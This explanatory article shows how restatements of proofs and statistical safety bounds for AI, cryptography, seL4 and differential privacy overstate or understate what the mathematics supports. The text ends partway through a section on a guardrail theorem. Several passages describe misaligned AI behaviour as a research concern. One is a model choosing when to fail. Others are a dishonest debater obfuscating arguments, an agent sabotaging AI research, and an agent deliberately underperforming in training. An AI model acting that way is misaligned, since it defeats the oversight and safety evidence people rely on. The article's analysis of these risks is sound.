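# How non-specialists restate provable safety guarantees and bounded-risk claims for AI

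## What a mathematical safety guarantee says

A mathematical safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system has some property whenever certain assumptions hold. Cryptographers have published such statements about encryption schemes for decades, programmers prove them about operating systems, and some researchers now want them for artificial intelligence. A related statement, the bounded-risk claim, sets an upper limit on how often something fails, based on a proof or a run of tests. Most people who rely on these statements never see the original, only a restatement (any later wording of it) in a manual, press release, official report or advertisement.

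Here is an invented bounded-risk claim about an AI agent, that is, a language model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools:

"With 95% confidence, this AI agent fails on at most 1 in 1,000 tasks of the tested kind."

The meaning of that sentence depends on six things, some of them barely visible in its wording: the property, the system it covers, the assumptions, the source of the randomness, the number of uses and the type of evidence.

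### The parts of the sentence

The property being guaranteed depends on what counts as a failure, which someone had to decide. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on everyday tasks, reports that 17.1% of 84,600 attempts failed at least one safety criterion. One criterion required a plan to account for picking a child up from school, and 646 of 846 attempts failed it. An answer could fail by leaving out the pickup, so the 646 failures are not cases of children left waiting. The choice of property also changes the failure rate considerably. Among the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion.

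"This AI agent" means a particular model inside a particular harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and runs its tools. If the vendor updates either one, the tests were done on a different system, and the old figure applies to the new system only if there is reason to think the update made no difference.

The phrase "of the tested kind" contains most of the assumptions. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool then estimates whether the system stays under that limit. The estimate covers only accidental failures, so a certificate of this type gives no information about how often the agent fails when a user is deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

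The randomness comes from at least two sources. The tasks are a sample from a larger pool, and the agent may act differently when it repeats a task. Both sources are present in *LEAF* (2026), which tests whether robots controlled by AI agents notice and repair their own failures. *LEAF* has 40 tasks in three variants each and computes its 95% intervals over all 120 instances. When it compares models, it groups the variants by task because variants of one task are hardly independent. When a fresh agent retried the same failed instance with the same feedback, the outcome matched the earlier one in 54 of 60 pairs for the model Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 for Sonnet 5.5. A thousand runs of one task could produce the same number of failures as one run each of a thousand tasks, but the two results would support quite different claims.

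The "95%" describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this agent is safe. If testers repeated the whole exercise on fresh samples, the procedure would yield a correct ceiling on the risk at least 95 times in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) states the condition exactly: for every agent whose risk exceeds the limit, the chance that the evaluator ever certifies it must be no more than a fixed number (5% in the example). How many of the certified agents are unsafe depends on how many unsafe agents were tested, and the confidence level doesn't measure that.

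One in 1,000 is a rate per task, so a company that gives the agent many thousands of tasks can't count on zero failures. How the risk grows can also depend on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tests for dangerous abilities, where the evaluator hopes the agent will fail at a task such as setting up its own infrastructure. In their example, the task has four steps, and the agent tries each step ten times from a prepared starting point without ever succeeding. At 97.5% confidence, these results cannot rule out a success chance of about 8.8% at every step, which would give four successes in a row a chance of about 6 in 100,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the results keep the total risk that it completes the task under 1 in 100 for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt.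 If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the risk stays under that level for only 10 attempts.

Both figures also depend on an assumption that the tests do not check, which the paper calls the transport assumption. Under this assumption, the agent's chances in real use, after any history, are no higher than its chances from the prepared starting points.

The phrase "with 95% confidence" shows that the evidence comes from tests (roughly 3,000 tasks without a failure would be enough). The type of evidence can be harder to identify when a theorem relies on guesses. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives formulas that bound the overall risk of an AI system from the reliability of its separate layers, and applies them to a caregiver robot with illustrative values such as 0.95 for one layer and 0.90 for another. Its appendix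 states explicitly that the purpose is not to certify a real deployment. Even if the formula is correct, the result is only as reliable as the values put into it, such as the 0.90.

### Proofs about programs

Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked mathematics, that a program meets its specification, a precise description of the property being proved. Specialists who call such a program "correct" mean only that it meets its specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives the example of a function named "inc" that should add 1 to a number but subtracts 1. The function is still provably correct because its specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

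The same thing happens with less artificial code. Several people have written verified versions of leftpad, a routine that pads text to a given width. Their proofs concern the text's length as the programming language counts it, but users want the text to line up on the screen, and for some characters the counted length differs from the displayed width. The stronger property is hard to prove and may be hard even to state, since it depends on fonts and on what people see. The core Unicode standard, which defines the characters, runs to 1,243 pages, according to Computer Things.

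A large real example is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its developers take for granted. The verification boundary, which separates the parts a proof covers from the parts it does not, runs through the kernel itself. About 340 lines of low-level assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code lie outside it. The proofs also need a trusted base, meaning the hardware and tools that must work properly for the result to apply to the running machine. This includes the processor and the program that checks the proof. On some types of processor it no longer includes the compiler, because another tool verifies the compiler's output. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or work correctly. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so an attacker could still learn something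 from how long an operation takes without contradicting the proof.

The seL4 project also notes that proofs of some properties are unavailable for some platforms and configurations. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick rejects the inference from "I have downloaded seL4" to "I have a verified kernel".

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, point out that a proof is always about a formal model of a system. Their example is the row-hammer attack, which changes a memory cell without writing to it. The models behind these proofs assume, usually without comment, that this cannot happen, so a successful attack compromises the machine even though the theorem is still true. They compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. The theorem itself can also be hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading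 researcher in the field, reported needing about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

The proofs are still useful. The seL4 developers reasonably object to calling their assumptions limitations. With the proof, someone deciding whether to trust the kernel can concentrate on a short list of places where things may still go wrong, instead of examining thousands of lines of code for any mistake.

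### Proofs in cryptography

Provable security is a proof that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, sets out the usual form. The attacker is a program with limited computing time that may put queries to the system, for instance by asking it to encrypt messages of the attacker's choice. Suppose such an attacker, A, succeeds with probability p(A). The proof shows how to build a second program, B, that runs A as a subroutine and solves the hard problem with probability p(B). In the best case

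p(A) ≤ p(B) + a very small term,

and B takes hardly longer than A. Cryptographers call this reduction from one problem to the other "tight". If nobody can solve the hard problem with any real chance of success, nobody can break the scheme either. Often the proof delivers less, and p(B) comes with a multiplying factor. With a factor of a million, the attacker's chance might be a million times the solver's without contradicting the proof. The hardness of the problem remains an assumption throughout.

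The small term usually grows with the number of queries, which is where the query bound comes in: a limit, written into the guarantee, on how often anyone may use or question the system before the guarantee weakens or lapses. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, an internet standards draft, turn such bounds into instructions. AEAD is a form of encryption that both hides a message and detects tampering. In one of their worked formulas, an attacker who makes v attempts at forging a message of at most L blocks succeeds with probability at most

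v × 8L / 2^106.

To keep the proved ceiling on the chance of a successful forgery below a target p, an engineer must therefore change the key after v = p × 2^103 / L failed forgeries. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, sets its target at 2^-57. For messages of up to 1,024 blocks (L = 1,024), the formula then allows 2^36 failed forgeries, about 69 billion. Further attempts raise the proved ceiling further above the target, but passing the limit does not suddenly break the encryption.

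A single result can combine formal verification and provable security. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics, with the query bound explicit in the theorem. It warns that more complex reductions give a weaker guarantee. Machine-checking therefore gives confidence that the deduction is correct, but a correct proof can still establish little protection.

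### Asymptotic guarantees and impossibility results

The bounds above are concrete, meaning that they give a specific number for a given number of queries. Cryptographers also state asymptotic guarantees, which describe how the computation required or the error changes as the problem grows, but may not give a bound for any particular size. For example, a guarantee might state that an attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as keys get longer, where "negligible" means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length. This is little help to someone who has to choose a key length. *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) therefore recommends concrete bounds for real engineering.

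For AI, the asymptotic form may be more realistic. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants proofs that a training process with "enough resources", such as training time and good human data, will produce a system that meets a specification. It thinks tests on current models may be too weak as evidence and full formal verification may be too hard. It also says such guarantees are a long way off. One of its main candidates is debate, a training game meant to make honest answers the winning strategy. But in some versions, a dishonest player can quickly produce an argument that an honest player would need impossibly long to refute.

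Even a solution to this would usually leave a small share of failures. Standard theory treats these as random, but UK AISI raises the concern that a sufficiently advanced model might choose them, which bears directly on the example sentence. One failure in 1,000 tasks is tolerable in many jobs if it falls at random, but much less so if the agent can save it for the task that matters most.

An impossibility result is a proof that no system of a certain kind can have a certain property. It applies only to systems of that kind. *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* (2026) proves limits on ways of building pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The proof does not cover all of the standard class of constructions that cryptographers call fully black-box, because it needs a cap on how often the security reduction may call the attacker.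 According to the paper, all known earlier reductions stay within such a cap, so the gap may never matter in practice. But the theorem would not rule out a construction that exceeded the cap, and if one existed, "proved impossible" would be a false summary.

Testing also has impossibility results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, in their model, any valid evaluator needs at least a certain average number of failure-free trials to certify an agent, however cleverly it picks the trials. The result doesn't cover evaluators with other information, such as what they learn from inspecting the agent's internals.

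### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much one person's data can change what an organization publishes. Organizations usually achieve it by adding random noise to their statistics. Dibia, Lu and colleagues, in *We Need a Standard*, give the definition. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one individual's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all such D, D′ and S,

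Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller epsilon (ε) means a stronger guarantee. Delta (δ) is an allowance for rare events, often around one in 100,000 or less. NIST, the US standards institute, paraphrases the formula well in its December 2023 draft guidelines: the chance of any outcome is about the same whether or not you contribute your data.

How close "about the same" is depends on ε. If delta is zero, the two probabilities may differ by a factor of up to e (about 2.7) when ε = 1, and up to about 2,981 when ε = 8. If some output damaging to a patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance without her record, the guarantee allows that chance to rise with her record to 2.7 in 10,000 when ε = 1, and to nearly 30% when ε = 8.

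The blog *Ted is writing things* explains the same formula in terms of betting odds. The published output can multiply an observer's prior odds on one dataset against the other by at most e^ε. An observer who starts at even odds can become at most 73% sure when ε = 1, and at most 99.97% sure when ε = 8. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee provides only this upper limit.

Experts disagree on how large epsilon can acceptably be. Dibia and colleagues interviewed twelve of them. Five preferred values of 4 or less, one called 1 to 10 "medium" and anything above 10 "basically no privacy", and another would accept 20 for some complex data. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the range of answers shows that "it uses differential privacy" does not specify how strong the protection is. Epsilon alone does not specify it either, because its meaning depends on the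 unit of privacy, which may be a person, a device or a single record. One expert remarked that companies may say they protect users when they mean devices. The NIST draft adds that the guarantee about published statistics gives no protection if thieves get the raw data.

### Stronger and weaker restatements

In an example from NIST, a software vendor promises that its differentially private product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. NIST announced its final guidelines in March 2025 partly to help buyers judge such claims. The differential privacy formula limits a ratio between probabilities. To rule out all influence of a person's data, both ε and δ would have to be zero, and then the output would contain no information about anybody. A restatement is stronger if it claims more than the proof supports, as the vendor's does, and weaker if it claims less.

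Restatements of the sentence about the agent can be stronger or weaker than the original. "The agent is 99.9% safe" is stronger because it omits the kind of task tested and the confidence level, and replaces "does not fail by this rubric" with "safe". "They only tested it" is weaker. It gets the type of evidence right but omits the ceiling on the failure rate and the sampling behind it, so a listener could not tell the result from an afternoon of trying the agent out. Some restatements do both, such as "Mathematicians have proved that the agent usually works", which overstates the evidence and understates the success rate.

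Neither label settles whether a restatement is true. The agent may be safe in every sense anyone cares about, even though the tests did not establish it. Specialists also overstate their results. Levy and Perl offer a "definitive" upper bound on the true failure rate in their abstract, but they explain in the paper that the method depends on the sampling and on certain scores following a bell curve, which does not always happen.

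Several kinds of evidence show how people restate guarantees, and each has limits. Mathematical analysis can settle whether a new wording follows from the old one, but not how often people use it. Measuring that requires comparing and counting texts, and counts can be crude. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages, by Google's estimate, that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", but the count would have included any page *denying* that seL4 is unhackable. Case histories can trace where a condition was left out, but only for one claim at a time. Experiments can isolate the effect of a wording on readers, though usually readers with nothing at stake. Official documents record what an authority wrote, which may differ from what its staff understood, and enforcement records cover only the companies that a regulator chose to pursue.

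## Which restatements the mathematics allows

For several common restatements, a short calculation is enough to tell whether they follow from the guarantee behind them.

### From a clean test to a bound

Suppose the testers behind the invented claim about an AI agent gave it 3,000 independent tasks and saw no failures. Restating this as "It doesn't fail" is too strong. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tasks is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is about 5% at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and smaller at any higher rate. So either the rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, or the testers saw something that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

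For n clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact counts: 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. Reducing the limit by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials.

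Small samples give loose limits. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic evaluator admitted no false signals from 20 components. The upper limit on its false-admission rate is still 13.9%. This is within the 20% tolerance that the protocol had set in advance, so the result is labelled "SAFETY CONFIRMED". The paper states that this doesn't mean the evaluator has no false positives, but someone who saw only the label would be unlikely to guess that the rate could be as high as 13.9%.

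Drug regulators have used the same rule for much longer. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they require it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. With 300 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 even if the drug never causes the effect, so it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. It would be wrong to restate this limit as "the drug harms 1 patient in 100" or as "the drug is harmless".

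A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out. If the people scoring the agent miss half of its failures, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support a limit of 2 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Readers can't compute a limit at all without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that zero and near-zero results from AI developers count different things. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, while another counted whole challenges, with up to 30 attempts at each. A "0%" reported without the number of events may also be a small rate rounded down.

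The 95% is harder to restate correctly than the 3/n. An agent that passes the test can have less than a 95% chance of being safe, where "safe" means failing at most 1 task in 1,000. Suppose 1,000 agents from different developers take the 3,000-task test. Of these, 900 fail 1.1 times in 1,000, slightly over the limit, and 100 never fail. The 100 perfect agents pass, and each of the others passes with probability 0.9989^3000, or 3.7%, so about 33 of them pass as well. Of the roughly 133 agents that pass, 100 are safe, so an agent that passes has about a 75% chance of being safe.

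The answer depends on the population, even though the confidence level is 95% in all three cases. If only 100 of the 1,000 agents are over the limit, about 4 of them pass alongside 900 perfect ones, and a passing agent has a 99.6% chance of being within the limit. If all 1,000 are over the limit, 37 pass and the chance is zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates the odds before the test from the factor by which the result changes them. Suppose 520 harmful prompts produce no harmful answer. That result multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 2,000, by 0.77, so someone who began at 50% would only drop to about 44%. But if the question is whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of nearly 14 in favor of the lower rate.

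### From one use to many

If the agent's failure rate is right at the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, a company that gives it a million tasks a day should expect about 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far below the ceiling, so the company can't conclude that the agent *will* fail that often. "It almost never fails" may be a fair description for someone who uses the agent twice a week, but not for the company. To bring the ceiling down to one expected failure a day, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

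A user who runs 1,000 tasks at this rate should expect one failure on average but isn't certain to see one. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no failure is 0.999^1000, about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. The average is still one because some users see more than one.

If failures are not independent, the average number of failures stays the same, but the 63% chance of at least one no longer follows. At one extreme, all the tasks fail together, say because of one bad software update. The chance of any failure in 1,000 tasks is then only 0.1%, but a failure means that all 1,000 fail. At the other extreme, no two tasks ever fail together, and the chance of any failure is the sum of the individual chances. This sum is the safe upper limit when nobody knows how the failures are related. For 100 tasks it is 10%, slightly above the 9.5% for independent tasks. For 1,000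 tasks it is 100%, so it gives no useful limit.

Independence matters even more when someone multiplies probabilities to get a small number. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, a seller might multiply these and say that both fail together only 2% of the time. *R-BED* doesn't allow this unless someone has demonstrated independence. Without that evidence, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, with 10% occurring if the weaker safeguard fails every time the better one does. In some cryptographic schemes, risk grows with the square of the number of uses, as in the birthday bound, so even adding up the risk of each use would understate the total.

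### From the average to the individual

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs with a model's help.

The procedure starts with 99 past cases whose diagnoses are known. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the procedure lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones (meaning that shuffling all 100 would make no statistical difference), the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1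 to 100. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list.

Nothing in this argument requires the model to be good. A bad model just produces long lists. In symbols, for a patient X with true diagnosis Y and a list C(X), the guarantee is

Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 0.9,

and the probability is taken over both the new patient and the choice of the past cases.

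The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, so it doesn't support the restatement "there's a 90% chance that *your* diagnosis is on the list". Suppose nine-tenths of the patients have light skin, and the lists include the correct diagnosis for 98% of them but for only 18% of everybody else. The average is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, so the guarantee holds exactly as stated. But for a patient in the smaller group, the chance is 18%, a fifth of the restated figure.

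Hullman and colleagues report that applied papers occasionally make this mistake and call the sets "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare it to the familiar misreading of a 95% confidence interval. As a partial remedy, developers can name groups in advance and use variants of the method that aim for 90% coverage within each one, though these variants need more data. Coverage for every individual is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

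People must also decide how to use the list, which doesn't show which entries are more likely. In one strategy that Hullman and colleagues formalize, the decision maker ignores everything outside the list and divides the probability equally among the entries, in effect restating 90% as 100%. In another, the decision maker assumes every list has a 90% chance of containing the correct entry, even for patients like those in the 18% group. The lists may still be useful to such people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) gives experimental evidence that humans can use them effectively. But that finding is about the quality of decisions, and somebody can decide better with a list while misunderstanding the 90%.

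### From conditional risk to total risk

Even a correctly restated bound comes from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe *if* the argument is sound. What everybody wants to know is P(X), and

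P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report bounds a risk at one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the bound is wrong. The case where the argument is right contributes at most 0.99 in a million to the total risk. The case where it is wrong contributes 1% of the risk in that case. If that risk is 1 in 1,000, the contribution is 10 in a million, and the total is up to about 11 in a million. The one-in-a-million bound holds for the total only if the risk is also at most one in a million when the argument is wrong, and a failed argument gives no reason to think so. In the paper's example, the reported risk is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, so the total risk is just over one in a million.

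To gauge how often such arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones. This is an imperfect proxy, since many flawed papers are never retracted and physics may differ from medicine. Their better evidence comes from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the US. Before it opened, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. One analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

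The argument was flawed because it relied on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see. Observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however dangerous such collisions were, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their correction reduced the upper bound on the risk to less than one in a trillion per year. So the case supports the claim that expert safety arguments contain unnoticed flaws, but it doesn't show that the risk behind a flawed argument is high. That risk, P(X | not A), is the hardest number to estimate, as the paper acknowledges, and the paper's conclusions are quite sensitive to it.

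Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise than lower an estimate that is already close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. Adding independent arguments can support such a low estimate even when no single argument is good enough. For example, a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate; that stable ones could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge rapidly, which known physics suggests they couldn't do; and that even if they were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars ruled out rapid destruction of the Earth. Without such support, very small numbers mean little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal article, mentions that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10^−40, which is smaller than the chance of an error in anyone's reasoning.

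Ord and colleagues also say that a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. Machine-checking a proof nearly eliminates calculation errors, but it doesn't rule out gaps in the model, such as the one the row-hammer attack exploits. The restatement "the proof is machine-checked, so the risk is zero" is therefore invalid.

### From asymptotic to practical

3SUM is a standard computer science problem in which one must decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n², and for decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent. Many researchers assumed that none existed and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption by presenting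 an algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in the proof checker Lean.

"The 3SUM hypothesis is false" is an exact restatement, because the hypothesis was about the exponent. "Computers can now solve 3SUM faster" is a different claim. The saving is a factor of n^0.0008, which for a billion numbers is 1.017, or less than 2%. The notation O(n^1.9992) also hides a constant multiplier, and if the new method needs even twice as much work per step, it is slower on a billion numbers. Even if constants are ignored, the list would need around 10^376 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, before the new exponent halved the work.

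The result overturned a family of hardness assumptions at once, and later algorithms may have better exponents, so it would be equally wrong to call it trivial. But it doesn't imply anything about running time on an actual machine.

### What the debate theorems require

Theorems about AI debate are asymptotic too, and they come with more conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges. The original 2018 proposal included a proof that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with moderate memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that humans could supervise models that solve such problems, but argues that oversight research has to centre on learning.

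The 2018 proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this assumption for the honest debater. In the simplest version, one AI writes out every step of a long piece of work, such as a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A second AI points to a step it considers wrong, and the human checks only that step. If human judgments are perfectly consistent, the number needed does not grow with the length of the work.

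Real judges disagree, so the paper also covers judgments that are partly random. The work must then be stable enough that a slight shift in the probability of each human judgment shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of human judgments needed is proportional to K². A true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%.

"A constant amount of human judgment" can be far more than the few minutes' work the phrase suggests. With the constants printed in the paper, K = 1 gives about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. (The Lean version of the proof has different constants, and the paper advises trusting those, so 20 million may not be the right figure.) Raising 60% to 99% by majority vote takes about 130 repetitions of the whole debate. K may also grow with the number of steps in the work, T, and the method saves human effort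 only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the debate theorems treat human judgments as defining what is correct. "Debate finds the truth" is therefore a stronger claim than the theorems support. A closer restatement is "debate finds what very extensive human checking would have found".

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a logical circuit with s gates can compute the answer, a judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. The theorem assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so "23 bits are enough to oversee an AI" doesn't follow for systems that anyone can build.

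When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can make an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into pieces so hard that neither side can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having one AI make subclaims and the other assign probabilities to them. Under the theorem's conditions, the answers are correct on more than a 1 − 5ε share of questions, where ε is an error setting. The theorem requires that the AI can answer the subclaims and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion.

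"Proved 95% accurate" would omit these demanding conditions. Each may fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is and d is the depth of the debate. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and d = 5, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if each condition fails on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million and training comes very close to the best possible play.

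The 95% is again an average over questions, as with conformal prediction. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a guarantee for each question. In the paper's example, an AI claims that two-thirds of the published papers support some conclusion, when most do not. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be misreported, so checking one paper at random from the two-thirds said to support the conclusion exposes the lie with probability at least 1/4. Over d rounds the probability is at least (1/4)^d, so the debate has to run on the order of 4^d times to catch the lie reliably. For five rounds that is about 1,000 runs, times a slowly growing factor. Checking every branch of a five-round debate, with 99 papers at each step, would take about 9.5 billion checks.

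*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem of this type as one component of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument depends on four claims: training has brought the agent close to the best play, the best play is mostly honest, the error rate doesn't rise during use, and the remaining errors are tolerable in that setting. The debate theorem mainly supports the claim about honesty. The claim about training requires evidence that the agent is not deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn it a higher reward, and according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to get this evidence reliably.

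The claim about tolerance again requires multiplying the error rate by the number of actions. An agent that errs in 1% of its actions and takes 5,000 actions before the next reset may take about 50 bad ones. The sketch assumes conservatively that each error is as harmful as possible, so the argument works only if sabotage takes clearly more than 50 bad actions. It doesn't work where a single bad action could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues say their argument isn't strong with current techniques.

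The sketch was based on prover-estimator debate, and an early preprint on that protocol had an error in its main theorem, the kind of flaw Ord and colleagues had in mind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report in their July 2026 revision that three of the co-authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The guarantee still held after the fix, but until then a safety case that quoted the preprint's theorem would have relied on a false statement.

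### From "no system stops every attack" to "every system is useless"

Many impossibility results have the form "no system of this kind stops every attack", as does a theorem from NIST about guardrails for AI models. Another way to say this is that every system has some attack that beats it. Logicians call "every" and "some" quantifiers, and the meaning of a sentence depends on their order. Compare:

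- For every system, there is an attack that beats it.
- There is an attack that beats every system.
- Every attack beats every system.

Only the first line follows from the theorem. The second swaps the quantifiers, which turns a separate weakness in each system into a single weakness shared by all of them. The third replaces "there is" with "every", and "every system is useless" would be justified only if something close to this third line were true.

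Suppose there are three filters and three attacks, and each filter misses exactly one attack, a different one each time. No filter stops every attack, but each stops two of the three, and no attack gets past all the filters. A company could therefore stop all three attacks by running the filters together. If the theorem also covers combinations of filters, some other attack must get through, but the theorem may not establish how hard that attack is to find or how often anyone would use it.

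The same swap can hide a difference between positive guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, for every dishonest strategy there is an honest strategy that beats it on average, but the honest one may have to depend on what the opponent does. Li and colleagues prove that one honest strategy beats every dishonest strategy with overwhelming probability, and they consider this newer form of guarantee much easier to train for in practice. "An honest debater can win" is a reasonable summary of either theorem, but it leaves out this improvement.

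What "every" covers matters as much as where it appears in the sentence. Long before the new 3SUM algorithm, mathematicians had proved that every method in a restricted class, known as 3-linear decision trees, needs on the order of n² steps. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the new algorithm, which is faster because it uses integer matrix multiplication, an operation such trees cannot perform. Anyone who had shortened the old result to "3SUM provably needs n² steps" would now be wrong.

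Kaur gives a theorem about AI safety tests that is easy to overstate. It assumes a fixed rule for scoring answers as harmful and at most 100,000 roughly independent prompts. If the harm rate to be ruled out is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, can't halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as large. The theorem doesn't imply that "safety benchmarks are worthless", and Kaur argues against that claim. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false certificate below 5%. It is also wrong to say that the limit holds "regardless of the scoring rule", because a stricter rule counts more answers as harmful and may raise the harm rate above that threshold. A better test procedure can also provide more evidence per attempt. If a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single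 failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

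## Three AI results followed from paper to headline

A calculation can show that a restatement is invalid, but not who first got it wrong. For three recent AI results, the paper, the researchers' comments, an official announcement and several news reports are public, so we can find the step at which a condition disappeared.

### The guardrail theorem

Guardrails are the rules and filters that are supposed to stop an AI model from answering harmful requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, concludes that no set of guardrails can be robust. His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

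The proof is about a "checker", a program that receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. It outputs 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The main theorem is that for any checker C there is a truth T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

There is always some true statement that the checker can't verify, and the meaning of the theorem depends on which statement that is. The proof in Appendix A uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". Vassilev's example of something to check is a different statement, that a prompt x is adversarial and unacceptable under the policy. The theorem would be about attacks that get through if the checker had to miss truths like that one.

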